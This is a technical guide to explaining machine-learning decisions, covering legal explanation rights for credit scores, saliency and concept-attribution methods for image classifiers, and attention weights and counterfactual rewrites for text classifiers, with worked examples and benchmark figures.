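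### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out what this right means for credit scores.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive at least her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value.

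The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company cannot refuse to explain anything at all on the grounds of trade secrets. If it relies on them, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

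A counterfactual comes closest to what the court describes, but a single one may not be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used. If the bank told applicant 4 only that an income of 4 would have meant approval, the applicant would not learn that the missed payment also counted. The bank could fix this by sending both counterfactuals, or one of them with the importance scores.

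The bank's choice of explanation type therefore depends partly on where the applicant lives, even if the model and the table are the same. American law requires the principal reasons for the decision, while the European judgment allows counterfactuals. In both places, the explanation has to match what the model did, so the bank has to know how the method works, including whether it describes the model itself or a small tree fitted to it.

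### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether existing explanations meet the GDPR's requirements. They contacted about thirty specialists in AI and data protection, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour. The participants acted as in-house legal advisers to a fictional bank. The model was a real random forest trained on German credit data, with 81.5% accuracy.

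Each participant saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole and explanations of a single refusal from two of three methods (SHAP, DiCE and LORE). They judged each type of explanation twice, once for a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and once for a customer it had rated wrongly. Their answers differed little between the two customers.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Main reactions |
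|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Little help with the individual decision; not enough to contest it |
| SHAP, one refusal | 8 | Somewhat useful, but the chart was confusing; split on whether a customer could contest with it |
| DiCE | 6 | Helped them understand the decision; a small majority thought it suitable for contesting; poor for checking lawfulness |
| LORE | 4 | Opinions from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible"; not enough on the reasons |

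The experts preferred explanations of the single decision to the chart of the whole model, though some wanted both. They generally found all the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and several asked for plain text alongside or instead of the charts. The bank could address part of this complaint by improving the presentation, without changing its method. Other objections were about content. For example, one participant thought DiCE would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but saw no way to use it to assess the risk of discrimination.

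Nine people, only four of whom saw LORE, are too few to rank the methods, and State and colleagues do not try to. The participants were also lawyers guessing what an average customer would understand. Their answers are better evidence of what a customer would need to challenge a decision.

In two of the interviews, participants argued strongly that an explanation should include a justification as well as an account of how the model reached its output. None of the four explanation types provides a justification. Applicant 4 could receive all four and still not know why a missed payment subtracts 0.6 points, or whether the bank is entitled to count it.

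## Choosing an explanation for an image classifier

The bank could produce most of its explanations with little more than its model and some past applications. A hospital that wants to explain an image classifier must first check what it has access to, because some explanations require the network's internals and others require extra images or a second model.

| Explanation | What the clinician sees | What the hospital needs |
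|---|---|---|
| Saliency map by pixel | A score for every pixel | Gradients for most methods, only the model's outputs for RISE |
| Saliency map by region | A score for each patch or coarse area | The model's outputs for LIME, gradients and a convolutional layer for Grad-CAM |
| Concept attribution | How strongly a diagnosis depends on a named sign | Example pictures of the sign, and the network's activations and gradients |
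| Prototype | Parts of the scan next to similar parts of earlier scans | Usually a new model, trained for this purpose |
| Counterfactual image | An edited scan with a different diagnosis | A generative model trained on similar scans |

### Saliency maps from inside and outside the network

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where the filter responded. In the last convolutional layer, filters tend to respond to things like parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where those parts are. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turn these grids into a saliency map:

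1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps *A<sup>k</sup>* of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the score *y<sup>c</sup>* for class *c* with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* cells of each map. This gives the map's weight.
4. Add up the maps using these weights, and set negative totals to zero (the ReLU function).
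5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps of four cells each, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2:

$$\text{ReLU}\left(0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}-0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

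The top right cell had a total of −0.6, which step 4 set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those areas probably belong to other classes, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. But without them, a clinician can't tell from the map whether part of a scan lowered the score or had no effect.

Grad-CAM is fast, since it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heatmaps are coarse. For VGG, an older image classifier, the heatmap has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

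Selvaraju and colleagues get finer detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative gradients as it passes back through the network. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal in question. For the cat, the product, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the stripes and left out the dog.

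RISE needs only the model's outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the average output over random masks that leave that pixel visible:

1. Fill a small grid, 7 × 7 in their tests, with random ones and zeros.
2. Enlarge it smoothly to a little more than the size of the image and crop it at a random position. This gives a mask *M<sub>i</sub>* with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens some areas, and record the model's output.
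4. Repeat this *N* times and average the masks, weighting each by its output.

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here *λ* is a pixel, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and 𝔼[*M*] is the average mask value. The small grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable. It also avoids switching single pixels on and off, which can cause large swings in the output.

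Suppose a scan contains a lesion and a printed label, and the model's output is 0.9 when the lesion is visible and 0.1 when it is not, regardless of the label. RISE gives the lesion a score of 0.9 and the label a score of 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1, even though the label has no effect on the output. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other parts of the same image.

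For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks with VGG16 and 8,000 with ResNet50, and some maps were still noisy, but the maps can be informative. When ResNet50 detected both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep, RISE showed that the network had mistaken the one black sheep for a cow, perhaps because its training data contained few black sheep.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another through attention. They often have no final convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM needs adapting, for example by treating the patches as the grid, while RISE runs on them unchanged.

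### Concept attribution

If a saliency map highlights a patch of retina, the clinician still doesn't know whether the colour, a blood vessel or a small bleed mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a concept-attribution method called TCAV, which has five steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures.
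2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations *f<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) in one layer *l*.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept vector *v<sub>C</sub>*.
4. For each image *x* of the class, compute how the class score *h<sub>k</sub>* changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.
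5. Count the share of images for which the score rises.

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C,\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

*X<sub>k</sub>* is the set of images in the class. If moving towards "stripes" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of the change counts, so a concept that raises the class score very slightly for every image gets 1.0, the same as a concept that determines the classification of every image.

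Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer.

TCAV's developers also tested it where they roughly knew the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, some of which were wrong, and then removed the captions to see how much accuracy fell. For cabs, the networks relied on the picture rather than the caption. For cucumbers, their reliance on the caption varied with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns, while people who saw saliency maps for such networks did little better than chance at judging whether the picture or the caption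 mattered more.

The medical test is closer to the hospital's case. The model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to make the model give that sign less weight.

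TCAV is therefore useful for checking a model, but its score describes a whole class, so it doesn't explain one patient's scan. The score also depends on the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. If all of a hospital's pictures of aneurysms came from one camera, the vector might partly represent the camera.

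The 2021 table by Bodria and colleagues swaps the labels for TCAV and RISE, marking TCAV as model-agnostic and RISE as model-specific. A hospital that gets only scores from its vendor can run RISE but not TCAV, so the table would lead it to choose the wrong method.

### Prototypes that take part in the decision

With ProtoPNet, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, made the comparison with earlier images part of the classifier itself. Convolutional layers turn the image into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors *z*. The network also holds ten learned prototype vectors *p* for each class, and it compares each prototype with its closest match in the grid:

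$$g_p(x)=\max_{z}\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

Training has three stages:

1. Adjust the convolutional layers and prototypes so that each training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and stays far from those of other classes.
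2. Replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that there is a real picture to show.
3. Adjust the final weights, pushing those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero. The model then relies less on reasoning such as "this bird is not a sparrow, so it is a woodpecker".

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a similarity of 6.499 and the wing matched another with 4.392. The model used these numbers directly to compute its score, so the explanation is part of the model's own calculation.

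ProtoPNet's accuracy on 200 bird species was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design, and with two of the six designs it was higher. But the hospital can't apply ProtoPNet to a network it already has, so it would have to train a new one and repeat the validation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, can instead trace a trained network's prediction back to the training images that affected it most, but a vendor may not share those images.

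*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on models of this kind, published from 2019 to 2025, and concludes that such models have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods. One reason is that the model doesn't show whether it matched two patches by colour, shape or texture. The review reproduces an example in which a related model gave similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. So a clinician can know exactly how a similarity entered the score without knowing which features the model treated as similar.

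Elhadri and colleagues report further problems with medical images, where many prototypes are irrelevant and prototypes align poorly with the region that matters. They also report a better result from PIP-Net, a model for bone fractures whose prototypes matched fracture types that doctors already use.

### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

In a table, a person can usually read the smallest change that reverses a decision, such as an income of 4 instead of 3. In an image, the smallest change may be invisible. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, and a program shifts every number by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

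$$150{,}528\times 0.001\times 0.01\approx 1.5$$

In a table with 20 columns, the same shift would raise the score by 0.0002. Real networks have a similar weakness, although they are not weighted sums. Kim and colleagues made invisibly small changes to a picture that did not show a zebra, and the network classified it as a zebra.

When a change too small for a person to see makes a classifier give an image a different label, researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. It also fits the definition of a counterfactual, which is a slightly changed input that gets a different output. But a clinician who compared the original and altered scans would see no difference, and would learn only that the network is fragile. Restricting the search for counterfactuals to changes in a few pixels doesn't solve the problem. On handwritten digits, a method called Guided Prototypes can change the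 class by altering a few pixels that a person barely notices.

For images, then, a useful "counterfactual" is a realistic picture with a visible difference, even if a much smaller change would also have flipped the class. A generative model can produce one:

1. Train the model on similar scans. One part, the encoder, compresses a scan *x* into a short code *z<sub>x</sub>*, and another part, the generator *G*, redraws a scan from a code.
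2. Search near *z<sub>x</sub>* for a code whose redrawn scan gets the desired output *y′* from the classifier.
3. Show the redrawn scan next to the original.

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\lambda\big(b(G(z))-y'\big)^2+d(z,z_x),\qquad x'=G(z^*)$$

This is the same search as in the loan example, except that it measures distance between codes instead of between inputs. ABELE is much like LORE, which works on tables, but it fits its decision tree to the codes of generated images. It returns some images with the same class as the original and some with a different class, and it needs only the classifier's outputs.

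The main drawback is that the generative model is hard to train well. It can also change things that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. If most patients with the disease in the training data were old, the "healthy" version of a scan may look younger too. The generator also redraws the whole scan imperfectly, so the hospital should compare *x′* with the redrawn original, *G*(*z<sub>x</sub>*), to avoid mistaking drawing errors for reasons for the diagnosis.

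### Saliency maps in the 2021 benchmark

Bodria and colleagues compared nine saliency methods on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They used small convolutional networks for the first two datasets and VGG16 for ImageNet, so the results don't cover vision transformers. Each cell shows the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

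| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.807 / 0.388 | 0.41 / 0.221 | 0.34 / 0.051 |
| LRP | 0.976 / 0.120 | 0.56 / 0.127 | 0.28 / 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.976 / 0.120 | 0.57 / 0.127 | 0.28 / 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.973 / 0.126 | 0.50 / 0.148 | 0.27 / 0.029 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.979 / 0.135 | 0.55 / 0.153 | 0.34 / 0.033 |
| XRAI | 0.956 / 0.151 | 0.58 / 0.144 | 0.40 / 0.086 |
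| Grad-CAM | 0.941 / 0.297 | 0.57 / 0.153 | 0.21 / 0.139 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.941 / 0.252 | 0.52 / 0.283 | 0.32 / 0.081 |
| RISE | 0.978 / 0.120 | 0.61 / 0.124 | 0.50 / 0.044 |

RISE came first or tied for first on four of the six measures. Methods that score regions mostly did poorly, especially LIME on small images. But XRAI, which adds up integrated-gradients scores over regions, came second to RISE on the insertion measure for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

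Bodria and colleagues later suggested that these tests may favour methods that score single pixels, and judged region maps easier for people to read. Such a bias is plausible because a region map gives all the pixels in a patch the same score, so the tests remove unimportant pixels along with important ones. However, RISE is an odd representative of pixel methods, because its masks start from a 7 × 7 grid, which is coarser than Grad-CAM's.

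*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers another explanation for RISE's success, arguing that RISE does so well on insertion because the test gives higher scores to spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information early. The paper prefers deletion, which starts from the real image, but its own method also does best on deletion. RISE and the two tests also come from a single earlier paper, and both RISE and the deletion test darken pixels.

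The size of RISE's lead also depends on the test set-up. When Petsiuk and colleagues tested VGG16 on ImageNet, the insertion score was 0.67 for RISE and 0.61 for Grad-CAM. In the 2021 benchmark, the scores were 0.50 and 0.21 for the same type of network. A hospital shouldn't choose between the two methods based on a single table of results.

LRP and DeepLIFT have almost identical results throughout, as one would expect of such closely related methods.

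The methods disagreed, for example, on an ImageNet photograph of ice hockey labelled "puck". LIME highlighted the ice, XRAI and Grad-CAM++ the player's stick, Grad-CAM the fans, and RISE the player. Bodria and colleagues then ran TCAV with three concepts and found that ice and hockey players mattered for the class, while cheering fans did not. That is a reason to doubt the Grad-CAM map, although the fans could still have affected the classification of this particular picture.

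On another photograph, the methods agreed and gave a result an engineer could act on. The correct label was "mask", but the network predicted "shower cap", and every map highlighted a straw hat in the background.

### Does the map depend on the model?

The data-type grid lists ten saliency methods for images in one cell. They all return a coloured overlay, and a clinician can't tell from the overlay whether it depends much on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

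The first test compares a trained network's maps before and after its weights are replaced with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The second test uses a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. For example, if a map for a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining the diagnosis.

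| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradients, Grad-CAM | Changed in both tests |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed almost the same when the weights became random |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the shape of the object stayed visible |

Guided Grad-CAM gave the sharpest picture of the cat, but much of that sharpness came from guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

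The third row comes from multiplying the gradients by the pixel values. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit always scores zero, so the digit appears in the map even if the gradients are random. The ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive changed almost immediately, but a person looking at the map could easily miss that.

Whether a method passes also depends on how one measures similarity. By SSIM, a measure of how alike two images are, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. Passing alone proves little, because a program that drew new random noise each time would also pass.

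Guided backpropagation did better in later tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. It uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer either method over the other. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed the test with random weights, but that test used a simple network and synthetic images.

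The test also works on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer built to explain its output patch by patch, and finds that randomizing the weights greatly changes the maps.

I would still avoid Guided Grad-CAM for scans. The later result shows that guided backpropagation can locate the right object in a picture that contains several. But a clinician usually needs to know which part of one organ affected the classification, and an outline of the organ's edges would look convincing even if the network had learned nothing.

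The hospital can't learn this from the data-type grid, because a good map and a bad one are the same type of explanation. Knowing the broad algorithm family isn't enough either, because plain gradients and guided backpropagation are both gradient methods. The hospital needs to know the exact steps, such as dropping negative gradients or multiplying by the pixel values. It can also run the randomisation test on its own scans if it has the network's weights. With only the vendor's scores, it would have to ask the vendor to run the test.

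## Choosing an explanation for a text classifier

A client who asks the comment-screening firm why it removed a comment can at least read the comment, whereas most patients can't read a scan. Suppose the firm removes any comment with an abuse score above 0.5, and its classifier gives "Only an idiot would buy this phone" a score of 0.92.

| Explanation | What the client might see | What the firm needs |
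|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "idiot" in dark red, the other words pale | The model's outputs for LIME, gradients for integrated gradients |
| Attention weights | Words shaded by weights from inside the network | A network with attention, and access to its internals |
| Rule on words | If a comment contains "only" and "idiot", the model flags it | The model's outputs |
| Changed sentence | "Only an expert would buy this phone", which the model accepts | The model's outputs, and usually a language model |
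| Similar training text | An earlier comment that moderators marked as abuse | The training data, and often a new model |

Highlighted words can hide how words act together, as the "not bad" calculation showed. A rule can show some of these interactions. When Bodria and colleagues ran Anchors on a film review, "sucks" pushed the rating towards negative, but together with "love" it switched the rating to positive. Their survey lists Anchors for text under "other methods", so a reader looking for rules could miss it. ProtoTEx explains a classification by showing similar training texts, but like ProtoPNet for images, it would require the firm to replace its classifier.

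### What attention weights are

Many text classifiers of the late 2010s were recurrent networks that read a text forwards and backwards and produced a vector *h<sub>t</sub>* for each word. An attention layer gave each vector a score *s<sub>t</sub>*, turned the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averaged the vectors with those weights. A final layer *θ* turned the average into an output between 0 and 1:

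$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},\qquad \hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

The weights *α<sub>t</sub>* take no extra computation, because the model already produces them. If the largest one falls on "waste" in a bad review, that does not necessarily mean "waste" caused the rating.

But *h<sub>t</sub>* may contain information from every word, not just word *t*, because the network has read the text in both directions. Suppose the final layer would score the vectors of a three-word text at −3.1, −2.9 and −3.0. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is −3.07 and the output is 0.044. If the large weight moves from the first word to the last, the heat map highlights a different word, but the total is −3.00 and the output is 0.047, almost the same as before.

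### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this happens in real models. They first compared how attention ranks words with the rankings from gradients and from leaving out one word at a time, using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. On IMDb film reviews, *τ* was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving words out. On posts about hockey or baseball, it never exceeded 0.14. In a simpler classifier that doesn't mix the words before attention, the correlation with gradients was between 0.65 and 0.81, which suggests that the mixing causes the low correlations.

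"Attention is not Explanation" also reports tests that changed a classifier's attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. The tests also looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words nearly settle the diagnosis. Comments with an obvious slur might behave the same way.

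Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with parameters it learned together with its other layers. Nobody had shown that a working model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

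They first forced all the attention weights to be equal. On news topics, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false positives, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Because attention made so little difference there, they stopped using the news datasets to test whether it explains predictions. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when no one deliberately changes them. The weights already varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those texts less surprising.

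Next they trained a whole network *a* to imitate the original network *b* while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Training reduces the first term, the difference between the two networks' outputs, and increases the second, the difference between their attention weights. On IMDb, a network trained this way scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, with an average attention distance of 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. But the attention weights were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found.

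In their last test, they gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores for two sets of hospital notes, for single sentences from film reviews (SST) and for full reviews (IMDb).

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
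| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights were much more useful than the alternatives, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. But those words may not have produced this network's output for one particular comment, which is what the firm's client is asking about. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and concede that their trained alternatives should worry anyone who wants a faithful explanation.

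Later work has mostly strengthened the case against using raw attention for classifiers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the adversarial training and got different attention for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived the formulas for a classifier with a single attention layer. Gradients and LIME both account for the final layer, but attention weights don't, so a word can have a large attention weight and no effect if the final layer cancels its contribution. Attention weights are also never negative, so a reader can't use them to tell an insult from a word that made the comment look milder. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, though it is hard to see why more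 layers after the attention would help.

Current classifiers are usually transformers, which have many attention layers. Sarpong and Commey name two standard ways of dealing with this. Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices *A*, after averaging each with the identity matrix *I* to allow for what a word passes on unchanged:

$$\tilde A=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\tfrac12\big(A^{(\ell)}+I\big)$$

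The other method extends layer-wise relevance propagation to all the layers of a transformer, including the non-attention layers. Rollout uses only attention, so relevance propagation is the safer choice for the firm.

Researchers still use attention to explain predictions, and Carvallo et al. (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, call the debate over it ongoing. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over whole sentences to explain predictions about legal cases, then deletes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. Anyone who shows a client attention weights as an explanation should run at least that check.

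Mihaila (*Learning to Explain*, 2026) trained a small network to predict from attention patterns which words a person would highlight. On hate speech, which was not in its training data, the network scored 0.473 for agreement with human highlights, against 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. But the test included only posts that the classifier had labelled correctly. If the firm's model removed a harmless comment because of a place name, a method trained to highlight what people find offensive could hide the mistake.

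### Changing the sentence

A counterfactual avoids the question of how much each word mattered, because anyone can run the changed sentence through the classifier. SEDC, a method from 2014, only deletes words:

1. Delete each word in turn and run the classifier.
2. If the label changes, return the deleted word as the explanation.
3. If not, try combinations, starting with the most promising deletions.

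The phone comment shows what can go wrong with this and other ways of editing. The scores are invented.

| Version | Abuse score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only an idiot would buy this phone. | 0.92 | Removed |
| Only an would buy this phone. | 0.30 | Accepted, but not a sentence |
| Only an amateur would buy this phone. | 0.60 | Fluent and close to the original, but still removed |
| I would not recommend this phone. | 0.02 | Accepted and fluent, but mostly new |
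| Only an expert would buy this phone. | 0.10 | Accepted and fluent, with one word changed |

The last version meets all three demands and shows that the word "idiot" was decisive. But it also turns an insult into something like praise, so the fourth version is better advice for the person who wrote the comment.

Newer methods use a language model to keep the sentence fluent. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) describes MiCE, which hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps to fit the opposite label. MiCE searches for the number of words it needs to hide. Polyjuice uses GPT-2, an early language model, trained further on pairs of original and changed sentences. The user can ask for a kind of change, such as a negation, and mark where it should go.

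Polyjuice generates its sentences without using the classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that they become an explanation only when someone runs them through the classifier and keeps those that change its output most. *TIGTEC* (2023) notes that Polyjuice must be trained on existing sentence pairs, which many tasks don't have. A firm with an unusual moderation policy would probably have to write its own pairs.

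With a large language model, a prompt can replace this training. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that FIZLE, which in its simplest form asks a model such as GPT-4 for a counterfactual, sometimes beats Polyjuice at changing the label with few edits. A single attempt often fails, so *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) runs the classifier on each attempt. If the label hasn't changed, it sends the sentence back to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or a written critique. It stops at the first success. Without that stop, later edits sometimes changed the label back.

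They measure closeness by comparing numerical representations of the two texts' meanings, where 1 means the same. They measure fluency by perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

If a language model gives every word *w<sub>t</sub>* a probability of 1/40, perplexity is 40. Lower perplexity means more fluent text. These results are for one language model, Qwen3-32B, rewriting texts for a BERT classifier. Each cell lists the share of labels changed, similarity and perplexity, in that order.

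| Method | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one request | 0.684 / 0.900 / 36 | 0.164 / 0.864 / 61 |
| CGG, told which words matter | 0.863 / 0.877 / 62 | 0.364 / 0.697 / 97 |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.980 / 0.878 / 33 | 0.732 / 0.536 / 50 |
| iFlip, all three kinds of feedback | 0.970 / 0.868 / 33 | 0.975 / 0.465 / 66 |

On film reviews, iFlip changes far more labels with little loss of similarity to the original text. On news, it nearly always changes the label, but similarity falls by almost half, presumably because a business story has to be largely rewritten to become a sports story. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 78.8% in changed labels for a 4.95% loss of similarity, but these averages don't show the difference between tasks. Abusive comments are probably more like film reviews when one insult decides the label, and more like news when the whole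 comment is hostile.

Pointing the language model to the most important words instead of the least important raised the success rate by only 1.09% on average, but cut the number of edits by about 11%. Wang and colleagues suspect that language models rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words. In their user study, iFlip scored 5.13 out of 6 for satisfaction and FIZLE scored 2.93, but only three people took part, so the scores are weak evidence of what the firm's clients would prefer.

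### Testing highlighted words

Bodria and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on three sets of reviews in 2021. Each cell gives the insertion score, where higher is better, then the deletion score, where lower is better.

| Method | SST | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.620 / 0.634 | 0.648 / 0.599 | 0.771 / 0.751 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.630 / 0.614 | 0.600 / 0.645 | 0.757 / 0.752 |

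A method that ranked words at random should score about the same for adding words as for deleting them, because adding a random half of the words leaves the same kind of text as deleting a random half. These two scores are close to equal. Integrated gradients and a simple gradient baseline did no better. On handwritten digits, LIME's two scores were far apart.

Bodria and colleagues doubted that the deletion test was fair, since removing a single word barely changes what a text means. That is a good objection to the first few deletions, but the test continues until no words are left, and half-deleted reviews are unrealistic inputs. Either way, someone who chose LIME from a list of perturbation methods would not learn from its name that both the usual way of altering the input and the usual test are weak on text. A guide grouped by data type can naturally include that warning in its section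 on text.

They judged explanation for text to be at a very early stage compared with tables and images, and repeated this in 2023. Tests have improved since then. Researchers now often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two tests that disagreed about the comment with two insults. With *r* for the set of highlighted words, the formulas are:

$$\text{comp}=b(x)-b(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{suff}=b(x)-b(r)$$

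Suppose an explanation picks out "idiot" as the reason a classifier gave a comment an abuse score of 0.92. If deleting that word lowers the score to 0.30, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.62, and higher is better. If the word alone scores 0.95, sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.95 = −0.03, and lower is better.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used these measures on 100 texts with a small decision model. Here the scores did differ between methods, with LIME, KernelSHAP and a related method all beating random scores and leaving out one word at a time. But the scores also depended on how words were removed. On one task, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when words were replaced with a mask token instead of deleted.

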